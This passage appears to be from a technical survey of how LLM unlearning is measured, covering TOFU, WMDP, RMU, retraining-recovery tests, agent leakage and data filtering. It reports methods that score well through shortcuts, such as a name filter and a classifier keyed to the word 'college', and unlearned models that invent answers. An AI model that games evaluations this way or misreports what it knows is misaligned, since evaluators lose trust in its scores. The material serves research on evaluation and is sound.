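A single ratio proves little, because the retain model also guesses right on some questions. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the ratios on all the forget questions. Let F_U(x) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most *x*, and F_R(x) the same share for the retain model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the widest gap between the two curves:

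D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

Forget quality is the p-value of this gap, which is the probability of seeing one at least as wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. When both models answer the same *n* questions, the p-value is approximately

p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the models differ, so a higher p-value is a better score. But a high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, which can happen because there is too little data. If the widest gap is 0.2 on the 1% forget set, which has 40 questions, p is about 0.40 and the method passes. The same gap on the 10% set, which has 400 questions, gives p ≈ 0.0000002, and the method fails.

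Forget quality depends heavily on the number of questions. In the builders' own checks, a model that had unlearned nothing got a p-value of 0.0005 on the 1% set and about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% set. Scores are therefore comparable only between methods tested on forgetting the same authors. A score also can't show that any particular fact is gone, since one surviving fact among 400 questions shifts the curve by at most 0.0025.

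The test result also depends on more than what a model knows. Maini and colleagues expected Llama-2 before fine-tuning to match the retain models on the forget questions, because neither had seen the authors in those questions. They write that the results confirm this, but the p-values were 0.17, 0.03 and 0.003 for the 1%, 5% and 10% sets, and the last two are low enough to reject a match. A likely reason is that the retain models had learned the style of the answers from the other authors. Retain models trained on different shares of the data did match each other, with p-values from 0.77 to 0.99.

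### Model utility

A ruined model can sometimes pass the forgetting test. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that outputs gibberish may find right and wrong answers equally unlikely, which makes its truth ratios resemble the retain model's. They therefore report a second score, model utility, which covers three groups of questions: the retained authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each group they compute the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE score, and max(0, 1 − R), which is high when the model favours the correct answer. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers:

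utility = 9 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m₉)

A single low score reduces the harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, utility is 9/(10 + 20) = 0.30, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.72.

### Results in 2024 and 2025

The 2024 release included four baseline methods. Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set, making the correct answers less likely. Gradient difference does the same while also training normally on retained examples. A third method keeps the model's predictions on retained examples close to the original ones, and a fourth trains the model to reply "I don't know" or something similar.

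None of the unlearning methods worked. On the 1% forget set, no version of Llama-2 got a forget quality above 0.01. On larger forget sets some versions did, but they were no longer usable. One answered a question about an author's plans with half a sentence and then repeated the word "running" over and over. Performance fell most on the material most similar to what was being removed. For example, when gradient difference was used to remove 5% of the invented authors, performance fell sharply on the retained ones, fell less on real authors, and barely changed on world facts.

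Forget quality soon improved, and by June 2024 *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 on the 1% set with Llama-2. This is a high score for the test, but with 40 questions it still allows a gap of about 0.1 between the curves. The same paper found that competing methods produced mostly nonsense on the larger sets.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison with *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework that runs many unlearning methods and metrics under the same conditions. They tried 27 settings for each of eight methods on a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which had to forget 10% of the authors. The table shows some of the results. "Forgetting" combines four measures of how little of the knowledge remains in the model. "Match" compares the model with the retain model under membership inference, a family of attacks that try to infer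 from a model's confidence whether it was trained on a given text. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Forgetting | Match | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
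| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO, the winner, lowers the probability of the forgotten answers much as gradient ascent does, but its effect weakens once an answer has become unlikely. It stopped at almost exactly the retain model's level of forgetting and lost no utility. This is a real improvement on the 2024 baselines, but with a match of 0.63, membership inference could still distinguish the result from a model that was never trained on the authors.

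The retain model's forgetting score is only 0.31 even though it never learned the facts, because it can guess some of them and has picked up the phrasing of the answers. Gradient difference scores 0.97, about three times as high. When Dorna and colleagues left the match with the retain model out of the combined score, gradient difference moved from last place to first, with 0.87. Dropping that comparison therefore means selecting the method that overshoots the retain model most.

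### Testing the metrics on models with known answers

The metrics are meant to detect whether a model has certain knowledge. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 of the framework's 16 metrics the way TrojAI tests trojan detectors, on a population of models with known labels.

They trained 30 models with the facts about the forgotten authors and 30 without. They varied the form of the training data to keep metrics from separating the two groups by superficial differences. Models with the facts learned them from the original question-answer pairs, paraphrased answers or biographies. Models without the facts were trained on the retained authors only, on the same questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of celebrities. A metric's *faithfulness* is the ROC-AUC with which it separates the two groups.

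*Robustness* concerns models that went through unlearning and look successful according to the metric. Dorna and colleagues altered these models in two ways and measured them again:

- They stored the weights with only 4 bits each, a common way to save memory. This adds no knowledge, so a metric loses points if it then reports more knowledge than before.
- They trained the models briefly on the forgotten facts and did the same to a retain model. If the unlearned model picks the facts up faster, the metric presumably missed something that was still there. For example, if the metric rises by 0.4 for the unlearned model and by 0.2 for the retain model, it gets 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

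They excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, because nobody would use such models. The table shows the best and worst metrics overall and a few others.

| Metric | Faithfulness | 4-bit weights | Brief retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
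| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (MinK++) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength, the winning metric, measures how much of an answer the model can complete without help. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to get the rest right, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly given all the preceding ones.

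The truth ratio was the most faithful of the 12 metrics, but Dorna and colleagues had redefined it as the probability of the correct answer divided by the combined probability of the correct answer and a wrong one. They did not test forget quality, TOFU's headline score, so the 0.95 isn't evidence of its faithfulness.

None of the 60 models with known labels went through unlearning. They either learned the facts in the normal way or never saw them, so a metric could separate the two groups perfectly and still misjudge a model that has the facts but suppresses them. The robustness tests do use unlearned models, but how much knowledge each one retains is unknown and has to be inferred from how quickly the knowledge returns.

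Dorna and colleagues also paraphrased the questions in their own experiments, because TOFU tests a model on the same questions that it trained on. A good score for the original model may then reflect memorised wording, and an unlearning method may only have broken the link between that wording and the answer.

### Small changes to the questions

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests larger changes to questions than paraphrasing, of the kind an ordinary user might make without meaning any harm. Its survey of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 found that 82% rely on separate lists of forget and retain questions, so no question involves both information to be forgotten and information to be retained.

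One test on TOFU joined two questions into a single prompt. The first asked for the name of an author born in Astana in 1952, who was in the forget set, and the second asked about an author born in Accra in 1953, who was not. A retain model made up an answer to the first question and named the second author correctly, as an unlearned model should.

The unlearned models usually treated both halves alike. The Llama-2 model trained to say "I don't know" refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forget questions and garbles them before they reach the model, let this prompt through and named both authors. Over the full set of pairs, ECO more often made the opposite error and refused. Both methods did much worse on retain questions in pairs than on the same questions alone. Gradient ascent's performance barely changed, but it was weaker to begin with.

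Refusing too much makes the model less useful, while revealing a forgotten author leaks the information that somebody wanted removed. Both failures happen because the method decides only once per prompt whether to forget, and TOFU's own questions never reveal this problem.

The second experiment used WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Thaker and colleagues took the harmless questions that a model should still answer correctly and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be forgotten. The original model generally did better after the change, perhaps because the new option was easy to rule out. But the accuracy of a model treated with RMU, the method published with WMDP, fell by about 28 percentage points, to near chance. A version with extra training for robustness did worse than chance in every subject.

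A published score for retained knowledge can therefore be accurate for the benchmark's questions but badly misleading about how the model answers when a user mentions the forgotten topic. Thaker and colleagues tested only a few methods, so the drop may differ in size for newer ones.

### Methods that fit the test

A method can also do well on a fixed set of questions without working on others. In TOFU, almost every question-answer pair contains the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches the question and the model's answer for names in the forget set and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. It blocked every forget question in the 1% and 5% sets and 99.7% in the 10% set, where it missed one pair that gave only a surname. It never blocked a retain question. The filter did not change the underlying model, which still contained all the information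 it was supposed to forget.

This name filter would fail TOFU's test, which compares the model with a retain model trained without the facts to be forgotten, because a retain model guesses instead of refusing. The filter would pass only if evaluators counted refusals as forgetting. It may be a sensible product feature, but a user can get around it by describing a person without naming her.

ECO's results on WMDP depended on an accidental cue in the prompts. The evaluation software puts a line before each question that gives its subject, such as "college biology". The word "college" appears in many of the harmless subjects but none of the hazardous ones. The classifier in the first version of ECO had learned to rely on this word and separated the two groups perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, its accuracy dropped to 37%, which is below chance.

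The developers of ECO had trained the classifier on the test questions and ignored the texts that WMDP provides for unlearning. Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier on those texts, and it did no better than chance on the questions, probably because articles look different from multiple-choice questions. A classifier trained on half of the questions performed about as well as RMU on the other half in biology, but worse in cybersecurity. The researchers recommend that benchmarks keep some questions secret, in formats that developers have not seen, and that papers state what kind of user or attacker a method is supposed to withstand.

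### Facts that surface outside the answer

All these tests are based on the model's answer or the probabilities behind it. Companies increasingly deploy language models as agents, which reason in several steps, search documents and call other programs before they answer. The benchmark *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) examines everything such an agent writes or receives along the way.

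The researchers invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and marked 1,000 of them for forgetting. In each experiment they put the secrets in exactly one place: the model's weights, its prompt, a collection of searchable texts, or a database. They asked the agent about these people and searched six kinds of text for the secrets, namely its reasoning, its requests to tools, the tools' replies, the passages it retrieved, its final answer, and a summary it wrote afterwards on request. A secret counted as leaked if it appeared in any of them.

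Where a secret appears depends on where it was stored. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented engineer and his date of birth. If the date is in the weights, it appears in the agent's reasoning and again in the summary. If it is in the prompt, it appears in the answer, and if it is in the database, it appears in a tool's reply. One of the methods they tested removes the date from the answer, but the tool's reply still contains it word for word.

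When secrets were in the prompt or the searchable stores, agents leaked them on 22% to 86% of questions, while TOFU-style tests detected no leak. This is only a limited criticism of TOFU, because it tests whether the weights contain a fact, and changing the weights cannot delete a record from a database. But it does mean that a company can't treat a good unlearning score as proof that a person's data is gone from its product.

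The more direct test of unlearning uses secrets stored in the weights. Yu and colleagues ran twenty published methods that edit weights and found none that demonstrably removed the secrets. With some methods, the agent still revealed the secrets when asked directly, which TOFU would also have detected. Others broke the agent or failed to match a model retrained without the secrets. A method that trains the model to refuse resisted all the questions, but there was no evidence that it had removed the knowledge. Only a technique that corrupts the user's input made the agent withhold the right facts and keep the others, and it doesn't change the weights. The best method also differed between base models, so a ranking on a single model is weak guidance.

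An agent that has broken down can appear to have forgotten the secrets perfectly. In one control experiment, adding a set of weights unrelated to the secrets made the agent break its required format on 92.8% of questions, and it leaked no secrets because it produced almost no output. K-Bench therefore measures how often the agent breaks down, and records a collapse instead of forgetting when this happens on at least half of the forget questions or at least half of the retain questions.

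In the 2024 baselines, the method that trained Llama-2 to say "I don't know" also stayed below 0.01 in forget quality on the 1% set, because the truth ratio depends on the probabilities of given answers and not on the answer the model generates. This suggests that TOFU does not give a high forget quality to every model that refuses to answer, as Yu and colleagues say it does. K-Bench uses a fixed list of questions without follow-ups and misses secrets that someone could piece together from fragments in different outputs, so its leak rates are lower limits.

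### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Refusal, filtering, scrambled inputs and edited weights all appear in the literature as unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve the word for one goal: a model that is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Formally,

Dist(ℒ(Θ′), ℒ(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

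where Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R is the retrained model, and τ is the tolerance. The symbol ℒ stands for a distribution over models, because training involves chance and produces a different model each time. Dist can compare weights or behaviour. TOFU's forget quality is a rough version of this test, with one model of each kind and one measure of behaviour.

Yoon and colleagues therefore object to how others use TOFU, not to the benchmark itself. They name papers that run TOFU without the retain model and count a method as successful if the model no longer reproduces the correct answers. Such a score measures output suppression, so it favours methods designed to block answers. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, gradient difference rose from last place to first, which shows how large the effect can be. WMDP has no retain model, so Yoon and colleagues class it as a test of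 capability suppression.

They apply the same standard to methods. They classify refusal training as a form of alignment and replacing one fact with another as knowledge editing. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* computes answers from the difference between two models' outputs, which they classify as an intervention at the time of use because it leaves the original weights unchanged. That method had a forget quality of 0.99 on TOFU, so a good TOFU score doesn't show that the weights have lost anything either.

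Suppression can also leave behind abilities that forget questions don't reveal. Suppose a company trained a model on worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission and must now remove them. The model might refuse to repeat the solutions but still solve new problems better because it was trained on them. A model retrained without the solutions would lack this improvement, so Yoon and colleagues want tests on new problems too, with the retrained model as the standard.

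Yoon and colleagues argue that the meaning of "unlearning" doesn't change just because retraining a large commercial model for every request is too expensive. Developers can use a substitute, such as the last version saved before the data was added, or make a weaker claim. Cost is hardly a problem for TOFU, because its retain model takes only a short fine-tuning run.

A harder objection is that the retrained model may be the wrong goal. It can still answer a question about a deleted document if the fact appears elsewhere in the training data, and it may invent an answer when it lacks the fact. Yoon and colleagues accept both as consequences of simply removing data. But a woman who wants a chatbot to stop giving out her address gains little if it also learned the address from another source, and she may prefer a refusal to a made-up address that belongs to someone else. For her, suppression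 that holds up under varied questioning would be the better result, but it would count as a failure when compared with the retrained model.

They are willing to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", as long as each qualifier determines which evidence counts. Thaker and colleagues had proposed a similar split in 2024, using "censorship" or "alignment" for blocking a topic whether or not it was in the training data.

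## Scoring the removal of knowledge that nobody planted

TOFU compares an unlearned model with a retain model. WMDP has no such reference because its target knowledge comes from ordinary pretraining. A method's result is therefore two accuracy figures, one that should fall and one that should stay the same. The second is fairly easy to interpret, but a fall in the first can have several causes.

### The questions and the texts

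WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants worked out how a language model might help someone at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions about the knowledge each stage requires. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

The public questions test hazardous knowledge only indirectly, so Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions that they had left out of the public set as too sensitive. Each model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones of the same kind. It doesn't show that they measure the practical ability to cause harm, and Li and colleagues note that a high-scoring model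 may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

Developers are not supposed to train on the questions. Li and colleagues provide separate texts for unlearning, with research papers for biosecurity and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. They did not try to remove the chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They check what the model has kept with MMLU, the broad exam also used in TrojAI's repair score.

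Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that Thaker and colleagues surveyed, 31% used TOFU or WMDP. Several relied on WMDP alone, although the WMDP paper warns that this may give "a false sense of model safety". The format is still standard. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, compares a new method with RMU by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

### How RMU works

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is the method that Li and colleagues released with the benchmark. It changes the activations that hazardous text produces partway through the network:

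1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, choose a layer, and draw a random direction *u*.
2. Feed hazardous text to the model being trained, and push its activations at that layer towards *c·u*, where *c* is a fixed number that sets their size.
3. Feed harmless text to both models, and penalise any difference between their activations at that layer.
4. Adjust the weights to minimise the sum of the two terms.

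If M(x) stands for the activations of the model being trained and M₀(x) for those of the frozen copy, the quantity to minimise is

‖M(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖M(x_retain) − M₀(x_retain)‖²

averaged over the texts, where α sets how strongly the method protects ordinary behaviour. The harmless text comes from Wikipedia articles. Training changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers stay as they were, but on hazardous topics they now receive a meaningless input.

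The first version of the paper called the method CUT and used a computed direction instead of a random one. This direction was the difference between the model's activations on "You are a novice at [hazardous topic]" and on "You are an expert at [hazardous topic]". The table shows the percentage accuracy of two open models before and after CUT.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
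| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The best of three earlier methods on biosecurity lowered Zephyr's accuracy there only to 45.2%, and it lowered MMLU accuracy more than CUT did. But some of CUT's damage doesn't show in the MMLU average. Accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed material. If all 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, a 30-point loss in two of them would lower the average by only about one point.

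Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge hidden in the unlearned model. They trained linear probes on its activations to pick out the right answer, which did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran GCG, the token-swapping search from the trojan competitions, on one question from each field. It extracted the answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

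Neither result shows that the weights have lost the information. RMU scrambles the activations, so one wouldn't expect a simple probe to read them. Nor would one expect gibberish from a model that had simply never been trained on virology. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), classifies RMU as a suppression method, which controls what the model does with its knowledge but may leave that knowledge in place.

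### What a score near 25% can mean

Anyone training a retain model for WMDP would have to decide which documents count as relevant, even with full access to the pretraining data. As Yoon and colleagues point out, a rule against helping bomb-makers might cover only explicit instructions, or it might also cover a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

Without that reference, accuracy near 25% may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but no longer uses it on such questions. It may also mean that the edit has damaged the model's ability to answer any questions on the topic, even those whose answers it could work out from the wording.

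That last possibility matters because the options often hint at the correct answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. A model that knows no biology but can use such hints could therefore score far above 25%. A drop to 29% may mean that a model has lost some of this skill along with the facts.

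O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. One has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately by the probability the model gives it, corrected for length, so the model can't compare the options.

Researchers disagree about whether suppression is good enough. Ren and colleagues think it may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, and that removal matters more for legal duties to delete data. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, count hazardous knowledge among the cases that need true forgetting, and conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. Much of the disagreement depends on who has the weights. Li and colleagues were mainly considering companies that keep their models on their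 own servers, where an attacker can send prompts and perhaps request some fine-tuning, but someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model for as long as they like.

### Retraining on some of the facts

Retraining can also test whether the knowledge was removed. If a little training brings the answers back, the model presumably still had them, but the training might instead have taught them afresh. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an experiment designed to rule out this second explanation.

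They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been the other year, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In the notation of information theory,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, Y the answer, and I the mutual information, which is zero only if the weights reveal nothing about the answer.

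Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from how well an attacker does:

1. Collect facts that say little about one another, and split them into five groups of 157.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
3. Retrain the model on four groups, which gives it 628 correct answers.
4. Test it on the fifth.

Training on the four groups can't teach the model the fifth group's answers. It can only undo a general tendency to withhold or garble facts of this type, so if the fifth group's answers return, the model still had them before this training.

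The experiment tested gradient difference, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers, mostly with Llama 3 8B. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by blocking one format. The questions about facts learned in pretraining covered the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU topics sorted into fairly unrelated categories, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The original WMDP was unsuitable because several of its questions depend on the same information.

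Deeb and Roger retrain the original model in the same way and report

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

on the fifth group. For pretrained facts it was at least 88% with every method, counting only settings that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When they turned up RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the event dates. The RMU model that Li and colleagues had released also regained most of its lost accuracy.

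The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returns, because it also counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the rate is 0.88. A model with no knowledge left would still score about 25% by guessing, for a rate of 0.42. Counting only the points above 25%, the unlearned model has regained 28 of 35, or 80%, which is still far from removal.

#### How far to trust the test

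Deeb and Roger planted facts in a model to test whether retraining can expose knowledge that is certainly there. They fine-tuned the model on invented people's birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, and it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze the first half, where they had put the facts, and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%. After retraining on some of them, the model got 83% of the rest right.

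The test could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, since revealing one would not reveal the others. It also works only for facts that are independent of one another, so it can't test whether a model has forgotten how to program, because practice on some programming tasks teaches skills that help with the rest.

WMDP carries the opposite risk, because retraining on hundreds of multiple-choice questions may also restore or teach exam technique. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on documents with deliberately false information about the hazardous topics, the models' scores on the topic often went up. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit cues in the questions. Such cues could also explain part of the recovery on WMDP. They are a less likely explanation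 for the event dates, where all the options are years and no answer stands out by its length.

Retraining doesn't need to involve the forgotten subject to bring it back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that shares no examples with it. A model that never trained on the forget set should not do this, because it has nothing to recover. For a company that publishes a model's weights, this is a worse problem than a deliberate attack, since customers who fine-tune the model could accidentally restore the knowledge.

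### Ignorance, refusal and damage

Retraining shows whether knowledge is still in the model, but not how the edit changed the model's answers. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines those changes for nine unlearning methods. It counts a model as honest if the model says it doesn't know the forgotten material and keeps saying so when asked again.

The model gets open questions about the forgotten material, and a follow-up question wherever it declines to answer. Its score is the share of the original questions where it declines both times. If it declines 80 of 100 questions at first and 20 of those 80 after the follow-up, its score is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20.

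A model trained to say "I don't know" often refused to answer but still did well on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which showed that it still had the knowledge. RMU brought accuracy close to 25% and did best overall among the existing methods, but its models tended to make things up. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, one RMU model invented a description. A model treated with NPO, a relative of gradient ascent, repeated abnormal tokens instead.

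For multiple-choice questions, Gu and colleagues add a fifth option, "I don't know". A model that picks it often seems to be signalling that it lacks the knowledge, but it might just favour that position. To check for this, they replace the option's text with "I like the weather in California" and keep its position. Some models treated with gradient-ascent methods picked the added option very often when its position was fixed. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, these models picked it at about the rate expected by chance, so their earlier choices had depended on its position rather than its meaning. They also answered far fewer general-knowledge questions correctly, which suggests that the models were damaged.

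These tests expose refusal and damage well, but a model can fail them and still have lost the knowledge. Language models often invent answers about things they never learned, and TOFU's retain models guess too. Passing is also weak evidence of removal. Gu and colleagues' method, ReVa, further trains an RMU model so that its activations on forgotten topics resemble those that accompany a refusal. Its score for declining twice was nearly double the next-best method's. This training makes the model safer to talk to, but it adds a behaviour and need not remove any information from the weights.

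### Models that never read the material

O'Brien and colleagues came close to building the reference that WMDP lacks. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and others on data without the documents that seemed to cover hazardous biology.

The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of key terms that a language model extracted from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biosecurity collection. It keeps every document with fewer than two of these terms, which is about 92% of the pretraining data. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, checks the remaining documents and keeps those it classifies as harmless. The strictest version skips this stage and drops every document with two or more terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

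For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues took the model trained on everything and applied circuit breaking, one of the most tamper-resistant methods of unlearning after training. Circuit breaking, a relative of RMU, trains small added matrices so that activations on hazardous text become orthogonal to their original values, while those on harmless text stay the same. The table compares the two kinds of model.

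| Test | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 868 multiple-choice questions | Better than no safeguard | Slightly lower accuracy than filtering |
| Answers rated one at a time | Accuracy near chance | Slightly higher accuracy than filtering |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No change | Protection soon lost |
| Question with a passage that contains the answer | Answers well | Answers poorly |

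Neither approach noticeably harmed general ability. The largest difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the models the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of it. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Earlier work had generally undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

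The filtered models provide a baseline that retraining tests had lacked. Deeb and Roger objected to measuring how quickly a model relearns, because nobody knew how quickly a model without the knowledge would learn it. A circuit-broken model that regains its score much sooner than the filtered models must have started with something they don't have. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text gives even clearer evidence, because the text didn't cover the topic and the filtered models gained nothing from it.

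The filtered models also show how models without the knowledge score on the benchmark. On multiple-choice questions they scored slightly higher than the circuit-broken models, which still have the knowledge, so ranking by WMDP accuracy would put the two in the wrong order. Gradient difference similarly overshot TOFU's retain model. Some hazardous text may have passed the filter and raised the filtered models' scores, but their near-chance results on answers rated one at a time suggest the effect was small.

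The passage test distinguishes missing knowledge from a damaged ability to read. Someone who has never studied virology can still read an abstract and answer a simple question about it, and so can the filtered models. Circuit breaking impairs this ability. That may be useful as a safeguard, because a model with a search tool could otherwise look up the missing information, but a model trained without the data would still have the ability. None of the models, including those that combined both safeguards, withstood an attack that fine-tuned them and also supplied the passage.

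The filtered model is only a rough retain model, because it differs from the unfiltered model in more than hazardous knowledge. The strict filter discarded over 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them probably harmless, and models trained on the rest saw some of it more than once to make up for the lost tokens. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it reached 50% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The filtered model is a reference only for this family of models. Checking unlearning in another company's model would require that model's training data and the money to train it again.

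O'Brien and colleagues suggest using their models to test unlearning, although that was not the aim of their study. A researcher could apply RMU to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered model, question by question, as TOFU does with invented authors.

### Invented facts and pretrained facts

TOFU's retain model gives it an advantage over WMDP, but the advantage is limited because unlearning methods don't work the same way on facts from a short fine-tuning run as on facts from pretraining. Only a few studies have compared the two directly, and they agree that planted facts are easier to remove.

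Deeb and Roger included such a comparison in their retraining experiment. Besides the three sets of pretrained facts, they used random birth years for invented names, which they first taught the model. After unlearning and retraining, the recovery rate for these planted facts was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, against at least 88% for the pretrained facts. The planted facts may even have been almost completely removed, because a model that had never seen them scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. If the model that had learned them scored nearly 100%, perfect removal would give a recovery rate of about 31%.

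RMU was the exception, with a high recovery rate for the birthdays too. It looks clearly worse than the other two methods on planted facts, but all three fail on pretrained facts. Testing only on the birthdays would have made the other two methods look successful, even though they don't remove what models learn in pretraining.

*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) tested five unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B, using real celebrities for the pretrained knowledge and made-up people for the planted knowledge. It used the same number of questions for each person and found that the planted knowledge was more vulnerable to unlearning. It recommends that benchmark builders look for more robust ways to put facts into a model.

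The same pattern appears in models that process images. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) pairs real faces with synthetic ones and real landmarks with fictitious ones. As unlearning proceeded, performance fell much faster on the planted half of each pair. One explanation the paper offers is that unlearning often amounts to fine-tuning in reverse, which suits facts learned by fine-tuning. Invented facts also have few connections to anything else the model knows.

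Methods can also rank differently. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared four unlearning methods with five knowledge-editing methods, which rewrite particular associations in the weights. The editing methods seemed to do better on pretrained knowledge, and basic unlearning methods on fine-tuned knowledge. The paper scored the models' answers but did not try to recover the facts, so the editing methods may have hidden the old answers rather than erased them.

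There is much less evidence about where in the network planted and pretrained facts are stored, because these comparisons measure how well models answer rather than which layers hold the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they didn't test this. Their experiment with frozen layers also shows that the builder can choose where a planted fact is stored, so even a careful map of planted facts might be little help in locating pretrained ones.

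The comparisons also don't show why planted facts are easier to remove. A celebrity's profession may appear in thousands of documents with different wordings, while an invented person's appears in a handful of sentences seen at the end of training. Matching faces with faces controls for subject matter but not for repetition, wording or timing. *PULSE* (2025), another benchmark for models that process images, deals with this by scoring the two kinds of knowledge separately. Finding the cause would require putting the same invented facts into one model's pretraining and another's fine-tuning, and varying how often and in how many wordings they appear.

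## Scoring circuit discovery on transformers with a known circuit

Researchers who plant a circuit in a transformer decide which components take part, what each one computes and how they connect. They can therefore score circuit finders, which are methods that take a network and return the components and connections responsible for some behaviour. Teaching a model an invented fact gives researchers less to check against, because they know what the model has learned but usually not where or in what form the model stores it. The two main ways to plant a circuit are to write the weights directly from a program and to train a transformer under constraints that force it to follow the program.

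### From a program to weights

Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, takes a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` holds the five letters and `indices` holds the numbers 0 to 4.

Elementwise operations change each value separately, for example by checking whether it equals "x". In a transformer, the MLP layers do this, since they process each position independently. Two other RASP operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares positions and records which ones each position should attend to, and `aggregate` averages a variable over those positions.

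The program for the fraction of letters so far that are "x" has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
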